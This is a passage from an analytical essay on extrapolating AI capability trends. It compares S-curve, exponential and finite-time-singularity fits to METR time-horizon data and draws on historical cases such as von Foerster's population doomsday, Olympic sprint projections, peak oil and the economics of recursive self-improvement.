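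The data that Ge and colleagues used stop just before Claude Opus 4.5. That model had arguably reached that ceiling before their paper appeared, with a horizon of roughly five hours reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview then went well beyond it, with horizons of about 12 hours and at least 16 hours. Those two results come from METR's enlarged set of tasks, so they aren't strictly comparable with the data behind the sigmoid. But the new tasks could explain the gap only if they made horizons about three times as long for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least four times as long for Claude Mythos Preview.

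*Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), by a writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, claimed that OpenAI and Anthropic had effectively debunked the paper by releasing new models on the day it came out. Releasing a model doesn't show how long its time horizon is, but METR's later measurements are strong evidence against a ceiling of about four hours.

They count less against what Ge and colleagues set out to show. The researchers describe a plateau as an alternative hypothesis, call continued exponential growth plausible, and say they aim to expose how fragile such forecasts are rather than make their own. They also concede that data alone can't rule out either possibility. Some of their other wording is stronger. They write in their abstract that the data do "not support exponential growth, even in shorter-term horizons", and *Position*, the version for the 2026 ICML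 machine-learning conference, replaces the question in the original title with the statement that AI capabilities "Are Not Increasing Exponentially".

### Two S-curves multiplied together

Ge and colleagues also propose a more detailed model, which gives a reason to expect a slowdown. They separate the ability of a *base model*, trained mainly on large amounts of text, from the additional ability that comes from training it to reason step by step before it answers. OpenAI introduced the first prominent model of this second type, o1-preview, in September 2024. Their formula is

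horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

where base and reasoning each follow a logistic curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants that the fitting procedure estimates. For models without reasoning, the bracket is simply 1.

The fitted inflection point is 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, base models had begun to level off, and reasoning kept the overall trend going for a while. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. Claude Opus 4.6 was already well above METR's long-run line in February, so the combined curve was too low. METR's series ends before July, so it can't show whether growth flattened when the curve predicted.

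Ge and colleagues support this model with a theorem. Suppose we multiply k logistic curves whose inflection points are evenly spaced in time, at a distance α from each other. Before the first inflection point, the product grows in proportion to e^(kx), where x is time. Between the first and the last it grows roughly like

exp(−(α/2) × (k − x/α)²)

and after the last it is nearly flat. On a logarithmic graph, this is a straight line that gradually bends over and levels off. Growth can continue long after the first component has flattened, as long as the others are still rising.

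The theorem doesn't account for the acceleration in METR's data, though. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors, and the growth rate of a logistic curve always falls. The growth rate of any product of logistic curves therefore falls too, and its doubling time gets longer, whereas METR's doubling time has become shorter. The regression formula can produce an acceleration, but only because of the "1 +", which is missing from the theorem. The bracket barely changes while reasoning contributes little, and growth speeds up for a time when that contribution starts to rise quickly.

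Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides some support for treating reasoning models separately. Epoch fitted eight types of curve to data up to a certain date on four measures of AI ability, then checked how well each curve predicted the following months. On three of the measures, including the logarithm of METR's horizon, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

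These results suggest that something new began in 2024, as Ge and colleagues say, but they don't show whether it is about to end. Each of Epoch's eight curves rises at a constant or increasing rate, at least after any break in the trend, so Epoch didn't test for a levelling-off. Several of the faster-growing curves also predicted well, and Epoch couldn't determine the exact growth rate.

### Plateaus called too early

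In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander replied to people who dismiss AI trends because all exponentials eventually become sigmoids. In his Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, he accepts that they do, but points out that the change needn't come just when someone is analysing the data. He gives three examples of people who expected a trend to flatten sooner than it did. He ranks Ge and colleagues first, treating their sigmoid as a prediction despite their disclaimer.

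Official projections of solar power come second. The researcher Auke Hoekstra has plotted projections from successive editions of the *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency's annual report, against the amount of solar power that countries actually installed. According to Alexander, each edition projected that yearly installations would level off or even fall slightly, but they kept growing as before. The agency presents its outlooks as scenarios based on assumptions about policy, not as forecasts, but they still misled anyone who used them to estimate future solar power.

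His third example is the United Nations' projections of birth rates in countries where they are falling. The UN repeatedly projected that the decline would slow, but each time it continued at the same pace. The decline has to end somewhere, since a birth rate can't fall below zero, and Alexander thinks South Korea's may have stopped falling last year. But knowing that there was a limit didn't help the UN predict when the decline would end.

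The energy agency and the UN may not have fitted S-curves to get their projections, so these two cases are mainly about forecasters' expectations. Sandberg and colleagues give examples of errors that came from the curve itself. A peer-reviewed paper of July 2020 used a logistic model to predict that the Covid-19 pandemic would peak in late October, with a total of 14.12 million infections worldwide. By the time Sandberg and colleagues wrote, a year or so later, there had been at least ten times as many. Governments' mistakes and later waves of infection explain part of the error, but predictions of this type consistently put the end of outbreaks too early.

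Predictions of "peak oil", the date when oil production starts its final decline, have a longer record. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that production would peak around 1970 in the United States and between 1985 and 2000 worldwide. American production did peak in 1970, although drilling in shale took it past that level in 2018. World production kept rising as forecasters made more and more predictions that it was about to fall. They had plenty of data and knew that oil is finite, though not all of them relied on fitted S-curves.

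All these cases come from people looking for plateaus that were predicted too early, so they can't show how often a predicted plateau arrives on time. For the airspeed record, which Alexander himself brings up, extending the trend would have been a worse mistake than predicting a plateau. The record rose from 976 km/h in 1945 to 3,331 km/h in 1965, doubling about every 11 years. At that rate it would now be around 140,000 km/h, more than three times the speed a spacecraft needs to escape the Earth's gravity. The actual record is still about 3,530 km/h, set by an American SR-71 reconnaissance plane in 1976.

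Alexander sees the airspeed record as a series of three or four technologies, beginning with propellers and turbojets. Each improved until it reached its limits. A better one then replaced it, until nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor. Many long exponential trends may be successive S-curves like these. If so, extending the trend means predicting that the next technology will arrive in time and be good enough. Ge and colleagues say METR's line can likewise be read as a prediction that new breakthroughs will keep coming.

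A slowdown in one technology doesn't show that the whole trend is ending, because a replacement may be on its way, but steady growth in the past doesn't guarantee that one will arrive. The airspeed record rose steeply until 1965, and anyone fitting a curve to it that year would have had good reason to prefer one that kept rising, even though no replacement was coming.

### Sprinting into negative time

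A curve can fit the data well, and even predict new data correctly for a while, but still give absurd results further out. Tatem, Guerra and colleagues plotted about a century of winning times in the men's and women's Olympic 100 metres in *Momentous sprint at the 2156 Olympics?* (2004). A straight line fitted each series well, explaining 79% of the variation in one and 88% in the other. They also tried more complicated curves but found no evidence that the extra parameters improved the fit.

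The women's times had been falling faster than the men's. If both trend lines are extended, they cross shortly before the 2156 Olympics, when the women's race would take 8.079 seconds and the men's 8.098. The 95% confidence interval for the first Games at which the women's time is faster runs from 2064 to 2788. Even this wide interval assumes that both lines stay straight, which is the most doubtful part of the argument.

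Rice (2004), in *Sprint research runs into a credibility gap*, replied that the same analysis predicts times of less than zero seconds in about 2636. Tatem and colleagues projected women's times of 10.57 seconds for 2008 and 8.079 seconds for 2156, so their line falls by 0.0168 seconds a year and reaches zero 480 years after 2156. The men's line reaches zero around 2890.

*The gender gap in 100-meter dash times*, on the website Calling Bullshit, extended the lines back to the first ancient Olympics, in 776 BC, and got a winning time of about 40 seconds, the pace of a brisk walk. It also checked the lines against the three Olympics that followed the paper. All the results fell within the original confidence intervals, and the men's line hardly changed. But the women's times were much slower than their line predicted, and including them moved the crossing more than 80 years further into the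 future.

Tatem may not have meant the projection very seriously. In HealthDay's *Women Will Outsprint Men at 100 Meters -- Maybe* (2004), he called it a back-of-the-envelope exercise, and *Calling Bullshit* suggests that the paper was a joke about extrapolation. But the method was ordinary, and no statistical test on the data would have exposed the problem. Rice found it by using the fact that a race can't take a negative amount of time.

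A METR-style exponential gives no obviously impossible result at the thresholds forecasters use, since time horizons of a month or a year are possible. The projection is therefore more reasonable than one that gives a negative sprint time, but there is also no easy way to see where the curve stops being valid.

### What simplicity can justify

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that the problem extends beyond statistics. He invented the word "grue" for things that are either green and first examined before some future date, or blue and not examined before it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The same observations therefore fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two hypotheses imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date. Goodman called this the new riddle of induction.

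Curve fitting raises the same riddle, because infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points and diverge after the last one. Goodman's solution was to project terms that people have successfully projected before, such as "green". This works for emeralds, since nobody has a serious use for "grue". It helps less in choosing between an exponential and an S-curve, because both have described many real processes. A forecaster who prefers one because of its record is relying on evidence from other processes, which is separate from how well the curve fits METR's data.

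Another answer is to choose the simplest curve that fits. Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober, in a 1994 paper on simplicity and predictive accuracy, explained why this can be more than a matter of taste. A curve with many adjustable parameters can follow the random errors in the data as well as the underlying pattern, and so it predicts new data badly. Building on a theorem by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, they argued for estimating a family's predictive accuracy from a score:

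score = log-likelihood of the best-fitting curve − number of adjustable parameters

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability of the observed data if the curve is correct. An extra parameter is worth adding only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1.

By this standard, the exponential will usually score better than the logistic curve on early data, even when the logistic curve is true. Suppose that horizons follow a logistic curve, that each of METR's measurements is uncertain by about 30%, and that the latest model has reached a tenth of the ceiling. The true curve is then 10% below the exponential at that point, and fitting this difference raises the log-likelihood by only about 0.06. It would take at least 16 models at that level to justify the logistic curve's additional parameter. A better score for the exponential is therefore a reason to use it for predictions,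 but very weak evidence that there is no ceiling nearby.

The score also applies only to certain predictions, because Forster and Sober's argument assumes that the new data come from the same process, under the same conditions, as the old. That assumption is fair for interpolation, and may still be for a model released a few months after the latest data. A projection to a work-month relies on it for nearly four more doublings. The straight lines through the sprint times passed a similar test of simplicity and did well for three more Olympics, but that was no reason to trust their predictions for 2156.

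## Curves that reach infinity on a date

Some forecasters expect the trend in time horizons to bend upwards instead of flattening. Growth is *superexponential* if it is faster than exponential, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Many superexponential curves stay finite at every date, but some have a *finite-time singularity*, a date at which the formula gives an infinite value. A forecaster who uses such a curve hardly needs to argue about thresholds, because the curve passes all of them before that date.

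### Doomsday in 2026

The best-known curve of this kind describes the human population. In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his University of Illinois colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They calculated that the population would become infinite on that date if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

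Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population down, which leads to a logistic curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought that people might be an exception because they communicate and cooperate. A larger population could then be better at overcoming natural hazards, and would grow faster for each person in it. A simple equation for this is

dN/dt = a × N^(1+k)

where N is the population, t is time, and a and k are positive constants. Growth per person is a × N^k. If k were zero, that would be a constant and the population would grow exponentially. With k above zero, it rises as the population does.

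To solve the equation, divide both sides by N^(1+k) and integrate from a starting population N₀ at time zero. This gives

N₀^(−k) − N^(−k) = a × k × t

which rearranges to

N = N₀ / (1 − a × k × N₀^k × t)^(1/k)

The bracket starts at 1 and falls steadily. It reaches zero, and N becomes infinite, at

t* = 1 / (a × k × N₀^k)

Infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time because each takes 2^(−k) times as long as the last. If k is 1, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … never exceeds 1.

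Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a curve of this form to 24 estimates of the world's population between the time of Christ and 1958. Their result was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is now the calendar year. The exponent 0.99 corresponds to a k of 1.01, so each doubling takes about half as long as the one before. The typical deviation of the estimates from the curve was 7%, and the margin of error on the date was 5.5 years either way. The authors added that Charlemagne, using the population figures available in his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

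The table compares their formula, evaluated at the middle of each year, with rounded United Nations estimates.

| Year | Curve | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 1990 | 5.1 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2010 | 11.2 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2025 | 131 billion | 8.2 billion |

The population stayed ahead of the curve for three decades. In 1987 Umpleby published an article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", which he lists in *Papers on World Population*, a bibliography of the debate. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), published as the predicted date arrived, the equation was more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections, and the population fell behind it only around 1993.

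The growth rates show the curve's failure much earlier than the totals do. On the curve, the annual growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which gives 1.5% in 1960, 2.7% in 1990 and 72% in 2025. The real rate peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%. It dropped below the curve's rate in the mid-1970s, but the population was then about 12% above the curve and stayed above it for nearly twenty years. The totals therefore still seemed to fit long after growth had stopped accelerating. For the same reason, a new AI model that lands close to a superexponential curve is weak evidence for it unless the doubling times are also shrinking as the curve requires.

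For most of history, more people meant more inventions, which meant more food, which meant more people. The curve failed because this loop broke at its last step in the twentieth century, when the food supply kept growing but couples chose to have fewer children. IBTimes UK reports that the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960.

### What the authors meant

Time (1960) reported that von Foerster was using the equation to draw attention to his warning that a population growing at an accelerating rate is heading for trouble. He didn't expect the population to become infinite, and picking a Friday the thirteenth out of an eleven-year margin of error was clearly a joke. The paper ends by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady. It estimates that this would require cutting the birth rate to about half its level at the time, and mentions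 heavy taxes on families with more than two children as one way to do it. The birth rate has since fallen by half, but the population is still growing because people also live longer.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" also made a serious, unconditional prediction. It concluded "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep up with population for at least three more generations, so that people would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". The prediction that technology would keep up has held up well, and it contradicted the pessimists of 1960, who expected food to run out.

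Mathematicians and demographers objected that the model ignored practical limits on how quickly people can multiply. *Science* printed two batches of letters about the paper in 1961, and in 1962 the authors published another article, "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". Its title suggests that they defended the date as a projection.

That answers the charge of false prophecy but not the demographers' objection. By mid-2025 the formula has the population doubling in just over eight months, less than the length of a pregnancy, so even as a projection it describes something impossible. The curve is already implausible by 2002, when it passes 4% a year, a rate that hardly any country has exceeded without immigration. The demographers' biological limit was real, but relying on it would have dated the breakdown about a quarter of a century too late, because families changed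 their behaviour long before they came near it.

### A tenth less time for each doubling

AI 2027's original timelines model, published with the scenario in April 2025, used the same kind of curve. The model estimated when AI systems would become "superhuman coders", able to do an AI company's programming much faster and more cheaply than people. One version started from METR's 80% time horizon, which it put at 15 minutes, and extended it to a threshold that one of its two main forecasters set at six weeks and the other at ten years. They gave about 40% probability to exponential growth and about 40% to superexponential growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

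They described this second curve in words and code but did not write out an equation for it. A computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), worked it out. Call the first doubling time T₀ and the reduction α, so that α is 0.1 for a 10% reduction. The second doubling takes T₀ × (1 − α), the third T₀ × (1 − α)², and so on. Adding up the first n of them gives

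t = T₀ × (1 − (1 − α)^n) / α

Solving for n gives the number of doublings by time t:

n = ln(1 − αt/T₀) / ln(1 − α)

The horizon after n doublings is H₀ × 2^n, where H₀ is the starting horizon. Since 2^n is the same as e^(n × ln 2), the horizon at time t is

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

The exponent is negative because 1 − α is less than 1 and so has a negative logarithm. For α = 0.1 the exponent is −6.58, so the bracket raised to the power 6.58 belongs in the denominator. The formula then has the same form as von Foerster's, with 1/k = 6.58, or k ≈ 0.15. Growth accelerates more gently than in von Foerster's formula, because each doubling time is a tenth shorter than the last instead of half as long. The curve still reaches infinity when the bracket reaches zero, at time T₀/α. With the model's central estimate of 4.5 months for T₀, that is 45 months after the start.

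Here is how long the curve takes to reach various horizons from 15 minutes, next to an exponential with the same initial doubling time:

| 80% time horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Work-month | 42 months | 28 months |
| Work-year | 58 months | 34 months |
| 1,000 work-years | 103 months | 41 months |
| 1 million work-years | 148 months | 44 months |
| Infinite | Never | 45 months |

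On the exponential curve, going from a work-month to a thousand work-years takes about five years. On the superexponential curve it takes 13 months, so the two forecasters' vastly different thresholds change the date only modestly.

### The 15-nanosecond test

The starting horizon doesn't appear in T₀/α. Reddit user mambo-12345 showed this by changing the starting horizon in AI 2027's simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. According to titotal, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, and the median moved only to 2035, even though the horizon had to grow by an additional factor of 60 billion.

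A factor of 60 billion is about 36 doublings. On the superexponential curve with the central estimates, those doublings, up to 15 minutes, take 44 of the 45 months, and the curve rises from 15 minutes to infinity in the final month. The simulation's most likely date is earlier because the simulation draws the doubling time from a range, mostly between 2.5 and 9 months, and assumes that AI speeds up research along the way.

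The test is a little unfair, since nobody would start from 15 nanoseconds and still assume that the next doubling takes 4.5 months. In von Foerster's equation, the growth rate depends on the population's size, so a smaller population grows more slowly and reaches doomsday later. If AI 2027's curve described progress at all levels, systems with a 15-nanosecond horizon would have needed about 16 years for their next doubling. But the model set the level and the doubling time separately, so its early dates depend almost entirely on T₀ and α.

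The date of the singularity therefore depends heavily on α, which was fixed at 10% in every simulation of the original model. Halving it to 5% would delay the singularity from 45 months to 90, and doubling it to 20% would bring it forward to 22.5. According to the caption of a graph on the AI 2027 website, each doubling gets 15% easier, which would put the singularity at 30 months. Eli Lifland, who built much of the model, agreed with titotal that the graph did not represent the model closely.

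The measurements are also not enough to choose between curves. Titotal fitted two superexponential curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to the 11 horizons METR had then published. One was AI 2027's formula, for which the best fit had an α of 8.4% and a first doubling time of 4.6 months. The other was a curve titotal calls "quadexp". Both fit the points closely and almost equally well, but by 2030 the first gives an infinite horizon and the second gives a horizon of a few months.

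Also in 2025, a LessWrong user reported that a hyperbola that reaches infinity in the near future fitted METR's horizons better than an exponential. But the comparison was biased in the same way as Ge and colleagues', because the user had fitted the exponential, but not the hyperbola, to the logarithms of the horizons. When a second user fitted both curves in the same way, the exponential did better on both the original and logarithmic scales, and the first user accepted the correction.

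Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo replied to titotal. They acknowledged several mistakes, paid titotal $500 for finding them, and agreed that their choice of superexponential function was "fairly arbitrary". But they found titotal's alternative curve less plausible than their own, and defended using judgement where there are no data, arguing that leaving out an important factor is also a choice. They considered their model the least bad one available. They also maintained that even someone confident that time horizons had no built-in tendency to accelerate should put the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 above 10%.

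Forecasters need judgement here because the data leave so much open, but the reply understates how much the concession about the function weakens the result. The superexponential simulations reach infinity within a few years because of the function chosen. Neither METR's measurements nor the general idea that doublings get easier implies such a date.

A further year of data hasn't helped much in choosing between the superexponential and the exponential. Starting from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in April 2025, and ignoring any speed-up from AI research, AI 2027's superexponential reaches 1.9 hours in April 2026 and the matching exponential reaches 1.6 hours. Malo and colleagues report a horizon of 3.1 hours for a model released that month, which is above both, and METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. By April 2027 the curves will be much further apart, at 38 hours and 10 hours, but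 METR has the fewest reliable measurements for tasks of that length.

### Can a time horizon be infinite?

The main argument for shrinking doubling times is about skills. AI 2027 suggested that someone who can do a one-month task needs to learn little more to do a two-month task, whereas going from one day to two may require new abilities. A work-month is about 21 working days, or 4.4 doublings from a day, so under the 10% rule the step from one month to two should take 63% as long as the step from one day to two. Titotal doubts that the argument about skills holds even for people. An amateur can get through a week's programming job by following tutorials, but a year-long job takes someone with years of experience, and AI systems have far fewer examples of long projects to learn from.

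Lifland's updated model, already online when titotal's critique appeared, let α vary and usually started the superexponential growth only at longer horizons. When titotal asked why the curve should change partway, Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that the argument from skills is much stronger at longer horizons. They thought going from 100 years to 1,000 was far easier than going from one day to ten, but they were less sure about weeks. This refinement is reasonable, but it makes the curve harder to test because the acceleration now falls beyond the range of the data.

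*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the December successor to AI 2027's model, gives a second argument: AI systems will one day outperform people on tasks of every length, so the horizon must become infinite on some date. A physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that someone who spends a quarter of a 40-year career programming does ten years of it, so a system with a ten-year horizon would already be superhuman. The physicist argued that its horizon could then grow to a hundred years and later a thousand without ever becoming infinite, much as chess programs have kept improving since they overtook the best players.

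Kokotajlo answered with a simple model. Suppose that an AI system starts a task with a head start over a person, but that the person makes faster progress from then on. The person catches up after a time equal to

head start / (person's rate − AI's rate)

If the AI's rate improves from one model to the next, the denominator shrinks. On the day the two rates are equal, the person never catches up and the crossing point is infinite, even though the AI is still quite ordinary. The physicist replied that people and machines both slow down and eventually hit a ceiling, instead of progressing at a constant rate. Kokotajlo agreed that the straight lines were a simplification but said that curves led to the same qualitative result.

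His model shows how a formula with a singularity could describe something real. But it describes the task length at which people overtake an AI, while METR's horizon is the length at which an AI succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time. An AI could beat people at every length and still fail at most very long tasks, as people do. AI 2027 had already noted in April 2025 that, under METR's definition, it wasn't clear that horizons would ever be infinite.

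The December model keeps the superexponential trend on these theoretical grounds, but extends horizons against *effective compute* rather than directly against the calendar. Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms, so the trend slows if investment or chip production slows. Users can also choose exponential growth. With Kokotajlo's other settings, this moves the full automation of coding from 2029 to 2034, or to 2030 with the recent doubling time of about four months.

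Kokotajlo doesn't treat the recent acceleration in METR's time horizons as strong evidence for his preferred curve. He notes that other benchmarks sped up at the same time, and nobody expects those to go to infinity. He thinks a more likely cause is that companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from repeated attempts at tasks, and they can't keep expanding it at that rate. He still considers it possible that the acceleration is the first sign of a singularity. He also worries that METR may have given up measuring time horizons by 2027, which would leave nobody able to tell whether they were growing exponentially or faster.

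### AI that speeds up AI research

The most familiar reason to expect superexponential growth is that AI could speed up its own development. AI 2027's model added this as a separate effect to every curve, so even the "exponential" one accelerated. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. AI that speeds up its own development would restore the feedback loop that broke in the twentieth century, when greater wealth stopped leading to more children, because a richer AI company can buy more chips and run more AI researchers.

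*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that Good's conclusion doesn't follow from his premise. The paper describes progress in terms of *algorithmic efficiency*, A, which rises when researchers find ways to reach the same ability with less computing power. For example, the training time needed to match GPT-2's performance on its basic training task has fallen by a factor of about 700 since 2019. If a 1% rise in A increases the pace of improvement by more than 1%, with all other inputs unchanged, growth accelerates by itself. If the pace increases by less than 1%, growth slows.

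This response, which economists call an *elasticity*, has two parts:

total elasticity = direct effect of A + (effect of A on AI ability × effect of AI ability on research)

The direct effect measures whether earlier discoveries make later ones easier or harder. In industries from farming to semiconductors, it has been well below 1 because new ideas become harder to find. The second part is the new loop, in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which finds better algorithms. If the total elasticity is constant, the result is von Foerster's equation again, with the elasticity in place of 1 + k. Any constant value above 1 leads to a singularity, but a constant value below 1 does not, even if AI does all the research.

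The elasticity is unlikely to stay constant in practice. Cunningham and colleagues list several inputs that could become scarce, including human judgement, good data and the computing power for experiments. A shortage of any one would weaken the loop as the other inputs grew, just as falling birth rates weakened the loop von Foerster described. Growth could then speed up for a while and slow down again, so they distinguish a self-sustaining acceleration from an explosion that reaches infinity. They also distinguish narrow abilities from broad ones, because AI systems might get rapidly better at optimising AI training while improving much more slowly at other work.

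Their tentative calibration uses the Epoch Capabilities Index. Acceleration would sustain itself only if each additional point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, and that it has been rising. In a July note on the paper for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

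The 9% may well be too high. The index has been rising by 14 points a year, so a 9% gain per point, compounded, would more than triple research productivity every year. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites an earlier METR study in which people consistently overestimated how much AI assistance sped them up. An engineer's output is also only one of the inputs to research.

What happens after AI has taken over all AI research is still more uncertain. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put the probability that software progress would then accelerate, at least at first, at about 60%. Their key number, r, is how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of the total research effort so far. They estimate it at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If research effort grows in step with software efficiency, each doubling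 takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. With r at 1.2, doubling times shrink by 11%, remarkably close to AI 2027's 10%, though for software efficiency and not for time horizons. At 3.6 they shrink by 39%, and at 0.4 each doubling takes almost three times as long as the last. The range therefore includes both an explosion and an abrupt slowdown.

The December model gives weaker support for accelerating progress. It tests whether progress would accelerate purely because AI systems got better at *research taste*, the ability to choose promising directions and experiments. With the central settings, each doubling of the research speed-up takes 20% longer than the last, and the doublings get faster in only 38% of simulations. In AI 2027's model, each doubling took about 30% less time than the one before. The team had also found that the old model left out diminishing returns to software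 research before full automation, assuming instead that doubling the research effort would double the rate of progress indefinitely.

Titotal found another flaw in how the old model handled this feedback. Its speed-up formula, when run backwards, implied that AI progress in 2025 was already 66% faster than in 2022, but one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3 to 30% faster. Like von Foerster's curve, this one required a particular acceleration, and nobody had checked whether it was happening.

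Anthropic says its staff went from using chatbots for short snippets of code to using agents that write and edit whole files. But in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety report published with the model in September 2026, Anthropic reported finding no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. This is evidence against an explosion already being well under way, but not against a weaker feedback loop that is getting stronger, because self-sustaining acceleration could begin long before the pace had doubled.

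Tests of AI systems as independent researchers have so far produced modest results. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that METR estimated people needed about 16 hours of work for each additional 1% of speed, most of it on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a record from March 2026, and they made only small contributions. The test is hard because the contestants had already found the easy improvements, but an AI will always face that situation if it is to keep accelerating research.

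*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares a research agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest. A robot that can reach only the low branches clears them quickly, and then the harvest depends on people with ladders again. For the acceleration to continue, each new robot must reach higher than the last by enough to make up for the apples already picked. Measuring how much faster a robot cleared the low branches can't show whether later robots will reach high enough.

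## Why a trend should continue

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume argued that neither logic nor experience can justify expecting the future to resemble the past. Nature could change its course without contradiction, and any argument from past experience already assumes that the future will resemble the past. So a past regularity supports a future one only with a further assumption. People who extend trends in AI progress usually either assume that a trend that has lasted a long time will probably last a good while longer, or look for the trend's causes and assume that these will keep operating.

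### Judging a trend by its age

In his Astral Codex Ten post on sigmoids, Scott Alexander recommends using *Lindy's law* if you have no model of AI progress that you trust. The rule is that a process will go on for about as long as it already has.

It follows from assuming that we have come across the trend at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life that has already passed, f, is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If the trend is T years old, its whole life is T/f years, so it ends within the next t years if f is greater than T/(T + t). The probability of that is

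P(trend ends within t years) = t / (T + t)

When t equals T, this probability is one half, so the trend is as likely as not to last as long again. Lindy's law therefore gives the median remaining life. The average is infinite under this formula, because a few trends would go on almost for ever.

Alexander's example is a geyser with a sign showing when it last erupted. If that was ten minutes ago, the formula gives an 86% chance of an eruption within the hour. If it was 100,000 years ago, the chance is about one in 900 million.

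He dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old and gives it a 2/(7 + 2) = 22% chance of ending within two years. The result depends heavily on the starting date:

| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, Alexander's date for GPT-1 (OpenAI released it in 2018) | 9 years | 18% |
| 2019, his usual starting point | 7 years | 22% |
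| 2023, start of the data behind the 131-day doubling time | 3.4 years | 37% |
| September 2024, first reasoning models | 1.7 years | 54% |

Someone who thinks that reasoning models began a new trend can therefore get more than twice Alexander's probability from the same formula. The projection of a month-long horizon in June 2027 starts in February 2026 and uses the doubling time since 2023. Lindy's law gives a chance of about 30% that the trend breaks during those 16 months.

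Alexander applies the rule to the time before a trend changes shape, which can mean speeding up as well as levelling off. The drop in METR's doubling time from seven months to about four is arguably such a change, and anyone who still dates the trend from 2019 has to explain why it isn't.

The assumption about a random moment is also doubtful, since people usually start writing about a trend once it has become dramatic. In 1965, when the airspeed trend was 20 years old, Lindy's law would have given it a 9% chance of ending within two years, just as it was ending. A single case can't refute a probability of 9%, but an engineer who knew the limits of jet engines could have made a better forecast. Alexander agrees, and thinks the best way to predict how long a trend will last is to understand the process behind it. He uses Lindy's law only for cases of complete ignorance.

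### What drives AI progress

Nobody is completely ignorant about AI. Companies publish what they spend, and researchers can estimate most of what the money buys.

*Training compute*, the number of calculations used to train a model, has grown fivefold a year since 2020 for the leading language models, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, close to the observed growth. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of that growth comes from higher spending and the rest from more performance per dollar.

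Spending has kept rising. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together made over $210 billion in capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the same quarter, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's computing budget is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

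The supply of chips is growing more slowly than training compute. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of chips. Almost all of these chips come from a single manufacturer in Taiwan, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). An earthquake or a blockade there could suddenly break the trend.

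Electricity has kept up so far. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects to have more than ten gigawatts in 2027.

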